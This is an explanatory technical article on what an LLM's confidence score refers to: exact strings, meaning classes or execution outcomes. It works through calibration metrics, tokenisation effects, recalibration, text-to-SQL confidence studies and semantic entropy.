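# What a Language Model's Confidence Should Be About: Exact Strings, Meanings or Execution Outcomes

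## What a confidence number refers to

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete. People use these models to answer questions, write programs and query databases. Because the models make mistakes, many systems attach a confidence to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that a person or another program can check before relying on the output.

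A confidence number, read as a probability, must refer to an event, meaning a proposition that may turn out true or false. In a weather forecast the event is clear, such as rain here tomorrow. For a language model it is often unclear, because one answer can take many forms. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, and two programs can do the same job without sharing a line of code. A confidence of 80% might be the probability that the model produces this exact text, that an answer with this meaning is right, or that running the output has the intended result. These probabilities can differ widely for the same output.

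### From strings to classes

Write x for the prompt and z for a complete output. The probability of z is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

This is the string probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it is the only confidence signal a model has by construction, and that someone has to elicit or interpret any other signal. The string probabilities of all possible outputs to one prompt sum to 1.

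To get from strings to answers, someone has to decide which strings count as the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write that decision as a collapsing function B, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a class. The prompt matters because "12" and "twelve" are the same answer to an arithmetic question and different answers to a question about spelling. The class probability is then a sum:

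P(class k | x) = the sum of p(z | x) over all strings z with B(x, z) = k

Nobody can compute that sum over every possible string, so in practice researchers estimate it from samples. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 outputs per question and used the share in each class as the estimate. If 40 of the 50 fall into one class, the estimate for that class is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.06.

The formula works for any B, so a model has no single class probability until B is chosen. One choice groups outputs that express the same answer to the question into meaning classes. Another groups programs or queries that give the same results on a stated set of inputs into behaviour classes.

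### Four queries for one request

Suppose someone asks a model to write a database query for the request "list the accounts with no approval on record". The database has a table of accounts and a table of approvals, and each approval has a field for its account number. To keep the sums short, suppose the model can write only four strings.

| Query | String probability | Result today | Result if an approval has a NULL account number |
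|---|---|---|---|
| NOT EXISTS: keep an account if no approval matches it | 0.30 | accounts without approval | accounts without approval |
| LEFT JOIN: pair accounts with approvals, keep the unpaired ones | 0.25 | accounts without approval | accounts without approval |
| NOT IN: keep an account if its number is not in the list of approved numbers | 0.25 | accounts without approval | no rows |
| Outdated "approved" flag in the accounts table | 0.20 | a different list | a different list |

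The third row depends on NULL, the marker that SQL, the standard database language, uses for a missing value. Comparing anything with NULL gives a third truth value, unknown, instead of true or false. If a list of approved numbers contains 4, 9 and NULL, the database tests account 17 by checking whether 17 equals 4 (false), 9 (false) or NULL (unknown). The condition "17 is not in the list" is therefore unknown too, and SQL drops the account because it keeps only rows for which the condition is true. Accounts 4 and 9 are dropped because they are in the list. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) explains that a single NULL in the column of approved numbers is enough to empty the result.

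Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, use the same trap to argue for dropping NULLs from query languages. They write that most people would call the NOT IN and NOT EXISTS forms equivalent, which is true when there are no NULLs. In their example, the first table holds 1 and NULL, and the second holds only NULL. NOT IN returns nothing, while NOT EXISTS returns the whole first table.

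Today the approvals table contains no NULL. Three collapsing functions give three numbers:

- If every string is its own class, the likeliest class is the NOT EXISTS query, with 0.30.
- If two queries share a class only when they return the same rows on every possible database, NOT EXISTS and LEFT JOIN go together: 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.
- If two queries share a class when they return the same rows on today's database, NOT IN joins them: 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80.

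All three numbers come from one model and one prompt, and all three are correct. Each class contains the one before it, so the probability never falls as the grouping gets coarser. If B put every output into one class, the confidence would always be 1 and would carry no information. A report that a model is "80% confident" in its query is therefore incomplete unless it states which grouping it uses. The grouping matters when somebody saves the query to run every night instead of once, because two queries that return the same result today may return different results when the data changes.

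### Score, event and correctness criterion

Much of the confusion about confidence comes from mixing up how a number is computed, what it is supposed to be the probability of, and how to check it. We call these the score, the event and the correctness criterion.

The score is the method used to compute the number. It might be the product of token probabilities, the share of sampled answers that agree, or a percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Even the same set of probabilities can be scored in several ways. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One such model, Laya, returns the largest probability as "answer_confidence" and a measure of how concentrated the distribution is (one minus its normalised entropy) as "confidence". Jev, a rival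 model, returns the largest probability rescaled so that an even spread counts as 0. If the four queries above are treated as four options, the three numbers are 0.30, 0.01 and 0.07. Only the first is the probability that the model assigns to an option. For a fixed number of options, Jev's number ranks cases in the same order as the largest probability, but the entropy-based number can reverse that order when there are three or more options.

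Some scores apply to a question rather than to a particular answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates an uncertainty score, which describes how unstable the model's behaviour is on a question, from a confidence score, which belongs to one answer to that question. In the database example, the spread over the four queries is the same whether the system sends the NOT EXISTS query or the one with the outdated flag, but the chance of a right result depends on which query it sends.

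*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) first defines its target as the probability that a given response is correct. It then estimates that probability from existing uncertainty scores and from how often the model was right on similar questions before, which a score computed from a single question cannot include.

The correctness criterion is the test applied to an output afterwards, and the same output can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the system sends the LEFT JOIN query and the reference solution uses NOT EXISTS. The LEFT JOIN query is wrong under exact match, but right if the test is whether it returns the same rows today, or whether it provably agrees with the reference on every database. The NOT IN query returns the same rows today but does not agree with the reference on every database. A confidence of 0.80 can therefore be about right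 under one criterion and far too high under another.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. It finds that papers often leave the criterion for correctness implicit, and that researchers compare results across criteria as different as exact match and equivalence of meaning. Some mismatches cannot be corrected. For example, a score computed only from meanings ignores differences in wording, so it cannot fully recover a label that depends on them.

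### Agreement and correctness

A class probability measures how much the model's outputs agree with one another, not whether they are right. Suppose the company in the example doesn't count a revoked approval as an approval, and the prompt doesn't mention this. The three queries that agree today would then all be wrong, because they leave out accounts whose approvals have been revoked, but their class would still have probability 0.80.

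In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show formally that a model's most likely meaning can have probability 1 even when every sampled answer is wrong. They also measured the gap between agreement and accuracy in commercial models, drawing 50 answers per question and having GPT-5.4 group them by meaning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer 83.5% of the time on average, and that answer was correct on 48.2% of the questions. Treating the agreement rate as the probability of being correct would therefore overestimate accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

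Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, distinguish two distributions over answers. The first is a credence: the probability that a given answer class is the correct one, given the information the model has. The second is the distribution of the answers the model generates. The correct answer is fixed, so the first reflects ignorance about the world, while the second comes from random choices during decoding. Work based on repeated sampling usually assumes, without saying so, that the two distributions coincide. They sometimes do, at least on average, and Nakkiran and colleagues have a theory of when to expect a match. But whether they match depends on the model and the questions, and the formula for class probability doesn't guarantee that they will.

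### Checking the numbers

Every standard measure of a confidence score needs the confidence and a label from the correctness criterion for each case. For example, a system might answer ten requests, giving five outputs a confidence of 0.8 and the other five 0.4. Three of the outputs at 0.8 and two of those at 0.4 are correct.

Confidence is calibrated when, among cases given confidence p, a share p are correct. Here the 0.4 group is calibrated (2/5 = 0.4) and the 0.8 group is overconfident (3/5 = 0.6).

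Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.10

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct output as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better:

Brier = (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.26

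AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing. Five correct and five incorrect cases make 25 pairs. The correct case has the higher confidence in 9 of them, and 12 are ties:

AUROC = (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and this is why good ranking does not imply calibration. Any strictly increasing function of the scores leaves every pair in the same order, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves in a line, while the Brier score is free to move. The same ten cases show it:

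| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (as above) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 (all halved) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (a constant) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The third row is the result of recalibration, which fits a function on labelled cases to turn a raw score into a probability of being correct. The fourth row illustrates the standard warning about ECE. Matta and colleagues use it to argue that calibration alone is too weak a goal, because a system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives good and bad answers the same score.

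The Brier score reflects both failings. It equals the squared form of the calibration error, minus resolution, which measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. In the first row that is 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.25. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show how much this can matter in practice, though only on small Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, the confidence that the models stated in words had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After recalibration, stated confidence behaved roughly like the constant forecaster in the fourth row. It stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%,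 and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.50.

Calibration also describes a group of cases rather than any single answer, as Brom stresses, so it can fail when the group changes. Brom set an acceptance threshold for Jev on English requests, intended to keep accuracy among the accepted decisions at 95%, but the threshold did so in only 8 of 51 other locales.

Ranking alone is enough for some purposes. A team that can review only a tenth of all outputs can use the order of the scores to choose which ones to review. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures ranking, because models often state their confidence on a distorted scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. But weighing the harm of a wrong action against the effort of asking a person requires a score that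 can be used as a probability. An AUROC of 0.95 does not show that outputs scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

Even so, published evaluations mostly measure ranking. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 papers test a score against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

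## The probability of one exact string, and what it can predict

The string probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in an output. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers with the tokens "It", "'s" and " Paris", which have probabilities 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product, 0.171, is the probability that the output begins with "It's Paris", which includes outputs such as "It's Paris, on the Seine". To get the probability that the output is exactly "It's Paris", we also multiply by the probability that the output ends there. If that is 0.80, the string probability is 0.171 × 0.80 = 0.137. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this last factor in its product. For short answers, leaving it out can matter.

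The event is also defined for software that draws each token at random using the model's own probabilities. Many coding tools instead take the most likely token every time, so they produce the same string on every run, even if the model gives that string a probability of 0.137.

### Why length matters

A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these is greater than 1, so each additional token can lower the product but never raise it. If every token has probability 0.99, the string probability is 0.90 after 10 tokens, 0.61 after 50 and 0.13 after 200. A function of 200 tokens offers many places to pick another variable name or another order of steps, so the model is unlikely to write exactly this version. A low string probability is therefore only weak evidence of whether the function works.

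The usual remedy is to normalise for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the string probability raised to the power 1/n for n tokens. In the example above it is 0.99 at every length. To see what this does to the meaning of the number, take the four database queries from the previous section and suppose that they have the following lengths:

| Query | Tokens | String probability | Geometric mean |
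|---|---|---|---|
| NOT EXISTS | 20 | 0.30 | 0.942 |
| LEFT JOIN | 24 | 0.25 | 0.944 |
| NOT IN | 16 | 0.25 | 0.917 |
| Outdated flag | 10 | 0.20 | 0.851 |

The model writes exactly one of these queries, so their probabilities must sum to 1, but the geometric means of their token probabilities sum to 3.65. The geometric means also rank the LEFT JOIN query above the NOT EXISTS query, although the model is more likely to write NOT EXISTS. A geometric mean is the probability every token would need, if all were equally likely, to give the same product. It is not the probability of any event involving the query. The arithmetic mean is the probability of an event, but one that involves only a single token. It is the chance of getting the same token again if someone picks a position in the output at random and redraws the token there.

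Such a mean can greatly overstate how likely the output is to be correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed a line of Python with a mean token probability of 91%, but the line has a bug. Among all the line completions in the study with a mean above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

### One string, several token sequences

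Even the full product is not quite the probability of a text. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts a given text in one default way, but the vocabulary usually allows others. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use a toy vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which can spell the word "cab" in four ways: cab, ca + b, c + ab and c + a + b. The model can produce any of the four, and the reader sees the same word. The probability of the text is therefore a sum:

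P(text | x) = the sum of p(t | x) over all token sequences t that spell the text

The usual product is one term of this sum, and no term is negative, so the product is a lower bound on the text's probability. Strictly speaking, the probability of an exact text is already a class probability, with a collapsing function that groups token sequences by the text they spell. Vieira and colleagues point out that if we score every possible text by its default token sequence alone, the scores can sum to less than 1.

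The full sum over tokenisations is impractical to compute for all but short texts. Geh, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) that computing it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The abstract of their paper alone has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenisations under Llama 2's vocabulary. Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw token sequences from a distribution that is easy to sample, divide the model's probability for each sequence by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

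Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that evaluations should use the sum over tokenisations. Chirkova and colleagues then measured the effect on GPT-2 and BLOOM, two older open models. The log-likelihood usually improved by less than 0.5%, and the largest improvement was 2%, on transcribed speeches.

These percentages are of log probabilities, so they make the effect on the probability itself look smaller than it is. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-2's gap was 0.005 bits per character. Over 100 characters this is half a bit, so the product understates the probability by a factor of about 1.4. The gap also varies widely between words. The sampler chose the default split with a probability above 0.999 for 90% of words, but below 0.5 for 0.7% of them, mostly rare words such as "temnospondyls".

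The error can be far larger for a single string. For "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the default split (Hyp, nop, atu, rist) held 0.0004 of the string's total probability, while another split (Hyp, no, patu, rist) held 0.9948. The usual product is therefore too low by a factor of 2,500. In texts generated by the three small models they studied, unusual splits became more common with length, and most were in code or in languages other than English. The usual product is close enough for a short answer in English, but it is worth checking for rare names, code and other scripts. A developer can rule out the problem by allowing only default splits and dividing their probabilities by their total. Vieira and colleagues show that this can only bring the model closer to its training distribution.

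From here on, string probability means the usual product.

### Equivalent strings compete

A much larger loss comes from different texts with the same meaning. Even a model that is confident in an answer must divide its probability between "computer" and "PC", or among "USA", "United States" and "United States of America". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect and showed how it can lead to wrong choices. At the time, researchers commonly tested models on multiple-choice questions by computing the string probability of each option and taking the highest. In one such question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves little for the correct option, "whirlpool bath", which is a rare phrase,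 so a common word like "puddle" can get a higher probability.

Their correction divides out how common a phrase is. It compares the probability of option y after the question x with its probability after a neutral phrase from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | neutral phrase)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.0001 after the neutral phrase and 0.02 after the question, while "puddle" has 0.003 and 0.03. "Puddle" is the more probable string after the question, but "whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score, 200 to 10.

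On the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while choosing by length-normalised score gave 77.2%. A score of 200 is also not a probability, so the correction can be used to choose between options but doesn't measure confidence in the choice.

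Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, asked how often competition could have changed a choice at all. Add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever is missing from 1 went to strings outside the list, and in the worst case all of it belongs to synonyms of the runner-up. So competition cannot change the choice if

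1 − (total probability of the listed options) < p(top option) − p(second option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35 and all other strings together have 0.10. Even if "puddle" gained the whole 0.10, it would only reach 0.45. If the probabilities were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, "puddle" could reach 0.55, so the choice would no longer be guaranteed, although it might still be the same. The bound requires that no option is the beginning of another, because the probability of "bath" includes that of "bathtub" unless the end of the string is counted.

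The bound guarantees the choice of class but not the exact probability of that class. In the example with 0.10 of the probability outside the list, the probability of the class "whirlpool bath" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that listing the options in the prompt is an easy way to satisfy the condition. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of the instruction-tuned models they tested, which included FLAN-T5 XXL and an early InstructGPT. But raising the probability on the options did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had no instruction tuning, became less accurate when the prompt listed the options. For the models that did benefit from the list, the correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally reduced accuracy.

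Competition is therefore manageable for multiple-choice questions when the model follows instructions. Open questions and programs have no list of options to put in the prompt, so the bound doesn't help with them. One approach is to sample many answers and group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Another, which takes less compute, is to keep the string probability and measure how well it still predicts success.

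### From exact match to passing tests

Spiess and colleagues tested this on code with GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B, which are now old models. Their most realistic task used 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects. The models completed a line of each function, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers checked each completion in two ways, by whether the line was identical to the original and by whether the project's tests passed.

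GPT-3.5's completions passed the tests in 33.22% of cases and matched the original line in 23.96%. About half of the passing completions did not match, according to the paper, and 6.89% of the matching ones did not pass. These statements can't all be right as worded. If 6.89% of the exact matches failed, that is only 1.65% of all completions. Then 22.31% both matched and passed, and only a third of the passing completions differed from the original. If 6.89% is instead a share of all completions, the numbers fit:

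| Share of all completions | Passed tests | Failed tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original line | 17.07% | 6.89% | 23.96% |
| Different from the original line | 16.15% | 59.89% | 76.04% |
| Total | 33.22% | 66.78% | 100% |

On this reading, 16.15 of 33.22, or 49%, of the passing completions differ from the original, and 29% of the exact copies failed the tests, which seems like a lot. Spiess and colleagues attribute such failures to "flaky" tests, whose results depend on things like the network or the order of execution. A rate of 29% is possible, because a completion counted as passing only if all of the project's tests passed, and 19 of the 50 projects already had failing tests. So the share of all completions is the more likely reading, though the paper doesn't make this clear. On either reading, a completion can pass the tests without matching the original, and an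 exact copy can fail them.

This has a large effect on calibration. The raw scores were well calibrated only for exact match. Against the tests, GPT-3.5's string probability had an ECE of 0.15, and the mean token probability had an ECE of 0.46. To compare the two criteria fairly, Spiess and colleagues use a skill score, which measures by how much a score beats a forecaster that always reports the overall success rate:

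skill = 1 − (Brier score of the confidence) / (Brier score of the constant forecaster)

A perfect score has a skill of 1, the constant forecaster has 0, and anything worse is negative. The German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The table gives the skill of the string probability on line completion, after the recalibration described below:

| Model | Exact match | Passing tests |
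|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Codex | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| CodeGen2-16B | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Both columns use the same completions and the same score, and differ only in the criterion. Training explains much of the gap. A model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote, so the probability it gives a line is close to an estimate of whether the original author wrote that line. It is a less direct estimate of whether the line passes the tests, because many other lines would also pass.

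The gap is larger when the model writes whole functions. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the tasks, but its string probability had a Brier score of 0.71. A forecaster that always reported 0 would have scored 0.72. The string probabilities were close to zero for almost every function, right or wrong, as we would expect from products of many token probabilities. The mean token probability did much better, with a Brier score of 0.22. The raw product was far too low for functions and the raw mean was far too high for single lines, and no fixed rule for combining token probabilities was right for both.

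### Recalibration

Recalibration can correct a score whose scale is wrong, and the most common method is Platt scaling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, write it as

q = σ(w₀ + w₁ × logit(s))

Here s is the raw score, logit(s) is the logarithm of s / (1 − s), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A logistic regression on labelled cases finds the two weights, w₀ and w₁. With w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1, the score does not change. With the invented weights w₀ = −1 and w₁ = 0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.52, 0.5 becomes 0.27, and 0.01 becomes 0.04. As long as w₁ is positive, the scores keep their order, so the AUROC does not change.

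Spiess and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and applied them to the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. Averaged over models, tasks and scores, ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Most of the problem remains, though, because rescaling can lower ECE even when a score has no relation to correctness. In that case, the regression sets w₁ close to zero and σ(w₀) close to the overall success rate, so every case gets nearly the same confidence. ECE is then near zero for the reason given in the previous section. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse.

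On line completion, GPT-3.5's stated percentage confidence had an ECE of 0.42 before rescaling and a skill of exactly 0.00 afterwards. Its "true" or "false" answers about its own line also had no skill after rescaling. Only the two scores built from token probabilities had any skill against the tests, 0.07 for the product and 0.08 for the mean. The best result came from adding five similar earlier completions and their outcomes to the prompt, which raised the skill of the probability of "true" to 0.15 after rescaling.

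Recalibration also needs labelled cases from a similar task. Rescaling could require more than 64 of them to give any positive skill, and results kept improving into the hundreds. Weights fitted on one set of function-writing problems worked almost as well on another, with skill falling only from 0.14 to 0.12 for GPT-3.5's true-or-false answers. But when Spiess and colleagues fitted the weights for string probability on single lines and applied them to whole functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. A string probability of 0.01 is a bad sign for one line of code but normal for a function, so weights fitted on lines give good functions a near-zero probability of being correct.

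### String scores for database queries

Database queries are usually shorter than programs but still allow several correct versions. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, found that fine-tuned T5 and BART models were fairly well calibrated when writing commands for digital assistants but poorly calibrated when writing SQL. They preferred to score a whole query by its lowest token probability rather than the mean, because a mean over many easy tokens can hide the one doubtful column name. Later work has compared more scores on two standard question sets, Spider and the harder BIRD.

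*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) rescales the product, geometric mean, arithmetic mean and minimum of the token probabilities, and compares them with self-checking, in which a model reads the query and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". The product did better than the other three ways of combining token probabilities in nearly every comparison. The results support the subtitle's claim that there is no need to ask the model, but only for small models. With Llama 8B on Spider, the product had an AUROC of 0.785, while self-checking had 0.489, no better than guessing. With Llama 70B, self-checking matched the product on Spider and did clearly better on BIRD, with an AUROC of 0.796 compared with 0.747.

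In this study, CodeS and an OpenAI model (which the paper calls GPT-4 but identifies as gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) wrote the queries, but most of the scores came from other models, such as Llama. Llama's string probability for a CodeS query is the probability that Llama, not CodeS, would write it. These probabilities still ranked right queries above wrong ones about three times out of four.

Liu and colleagues added information from further samples. For each question they drew 20 more queries and counted how often each clause of the original query appeared among them. In one of their examples, the model selected a shipment number where the question asked for an invoice number, and only 15% of the samples contained this clause. The probability of the whole string mixes this doubt with harmless variation in the rest of the query, while the clause frequency isolates it. Multivariate Platt scaling then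 gives each frequency its own weight:

q = σ(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)

The experiments used a fine-tuned T5 model and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Raw string probabilities had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.42. Ordinary Platt scaling lowered it to about 0.05, but often by bunching many of the scores together. For Llama 8B on BIRD, most of the rescaled scores were around 0.3. Clause frequencies lowered ECE further, to between 0.02 and 0.04. They also raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06, because they add information instead of only rescaling the scores.

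Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, based a SQL-aware confidence score on token probabilities. The score leaves out tokens that cannot make a query wrong, such as extra spaces and optional keywords, and adds together the probabilities of interchangeable tokens, such as "select" and "SELECT", or the two common signs for "not equal". This is a small collapsing function that works token by token. They compared the score with the ordinary product and mean of token probabilities, with confidence stated in words, and with agreement on results, the share of sampled queries that return the same rows.

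The SQL-aware score was the best on both collections for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder. Leaving out the harmless tokens helped most. For GPT-3.5 on BIRD, AUROC dropped by 5.7% without this step, by 3.8% without merging upper and lower case, and by 0.5% without merging synonyms. Agreement on results was the best method that needs no token probabilities. Execution also improved stated confidence. When GPT-4o-mini received the rows its query returned before giving a percentage, ECE on BIRD fell from 0.49 to 0.30, which is still poor.

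| Study and scoring model | Score | AUROC, Spider | AUROC, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Sarawagi, Llama 8B | product | 0.785 | 0.746 |
| | self-check | 0.489 | 0.588 |
| Ramachandran and Sarawagi, Llama 70B | product | 0.797 | 0.747 |
| | self-check | 0.804 | 0.796 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | product | 0.712 | 0.691 |
| | product and clause frequencies | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Maleki and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | product | 0.772 | 0.724 |
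| | mean | 0.684 | 0.752 |
| | SQL-aware product | 0.799 | 0.814 |
| | SQL-aware mean | 0.689 | 0.831 |
| | agreement on results | 0.718 | 0.763 |
| | self-check | 0.573 | 0.595 |

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies, because studies differ in their queries and in the share that are correct. Still, Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the product of the token probabilities did better than their mean on both collections, including BIRD, whereas Maleki and colleagues found that the mean did better on BIRD with every model. Maleki and colleagues attribute their result to BIRD's longer queries, in which many slightly uncertain tokens lower the product. That explanation is plausible, but it does not account for Ramachandran and Sarawagi's result on BIRD.

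The other disagreement is about self-checking, which did well with Llama 70B and badly with GPT-4o-mini. The tasks differed as well as the models. Llama judged queries that other models had written, while GPT-4o-mini judged its own. All of these models are far behind those in use today, so the table is better evidence about which kinds of information help than about how well a current model would do.

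A good ranking did not make the scores safe to act on either. Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested a rule of running every query whose rescaled string probability is at least 0.9, with the scale learned on other databases. On Spider, 90% of the accepted queries were right, as intended. On BIRD, only 73% were right, and the rule accepted fewer than 3% of the correct queries. With the scale learned on the same database, the rule accepted more of the correct queries, nearly 9% on BIRD, but only 65% of the accepted queries were right.

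### Why a score for the wrong event can work

The string probability is the probability that a model writes one exact query, and none of these studies needed to know that. They used it to predict whether the query is right, with some success. To see why, split it into two factors:

string probability = class probability × the string's share of its class

The class probability measures agreement, which often correlates with correctness. The string's share of its class depends on how many other ways there are to write the same thing. Recalibration estimates how often outputs with a given score are correct, whatever the score means, so it can correct for the string's share as long as that share is about the same for every request.

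Suppose a system gets three kinds of request in equal numbers, and suppose that agreement happens to match accuracy:

| Kind of request | Class probability | Equally likely forms | String probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 | 80% |
| B | 0.80 | 16 | 0.05 | 80% |
| C | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | 20% |

If only A and C occur, the raw string probabilities are far too low, but recalibration can correct them. It maps 0.20 to 0.80 and 0.05 to 0.20, which makes the score as good as the class probability. If B occurs as well, the score 0.05 covers outputs from both B and C, half of which are correct. Recalibration then assigns them all 0.50, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish B from C. No function of the string probability can separate them, because it is the same for both.

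Much of the evidence fits this explanation. String probability is still somewhat predictive for SQL queries, which vary less than whole functions. Clause frequencies and the SQL-aware score improve on it by removing some of the variation unrelated to correctness. A scale learned on single lines of code fails on functions, because a function's exact string has a much smaller share of its class's probability.

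Recalibration also changes the score from the probability of a string to an estimate of correctness. A recalibrated 0.8 means that about 80% of the labelled outputs with similar scores were correct by whatever criterion produced the labels. If the labels came from flaky tests, as some did in the study by Spiess and colleagues, the score predicts whether flaky tests will pass.

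## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

One way to estimate the probability of each meaning is to sample several answers and group those that mean the same thing into classes. The estimates do not depend on how many ways an answer can be worded. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used this idea to define semantic entropy, which summarizes the probabilities of all the meaning classes in one number.

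Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its classes:

H = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + P₃ ln P₃ + …)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln k when k classes are equally likely.

### From ten answers to one number

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times and get ten differently worded answers. Six of them name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne.

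The method finds these groups automatically by testing for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same class only if each entails the other. Both directions are needed because "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998" but not the other way round. The test also needs the question, since "Canberra" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer and passed the two resulting texts to DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) mainly used GPT-3.5 for this step.

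The program takes the answers in order and compares each with one member of every existing class until it finds a match in both directions. If there is no match, it starts a new class. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if the six Canberra answers come first and the Melbourne answer last, 12 comparisons are enough. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. An entailment model's verdicts do not always follow this rule, so the classes can depend on the order of the answers.

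The simpler version of semantic entropy uses only counts. With M sampled answers,

P(C) = (number of sampled answers in class C) / M

In the example the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

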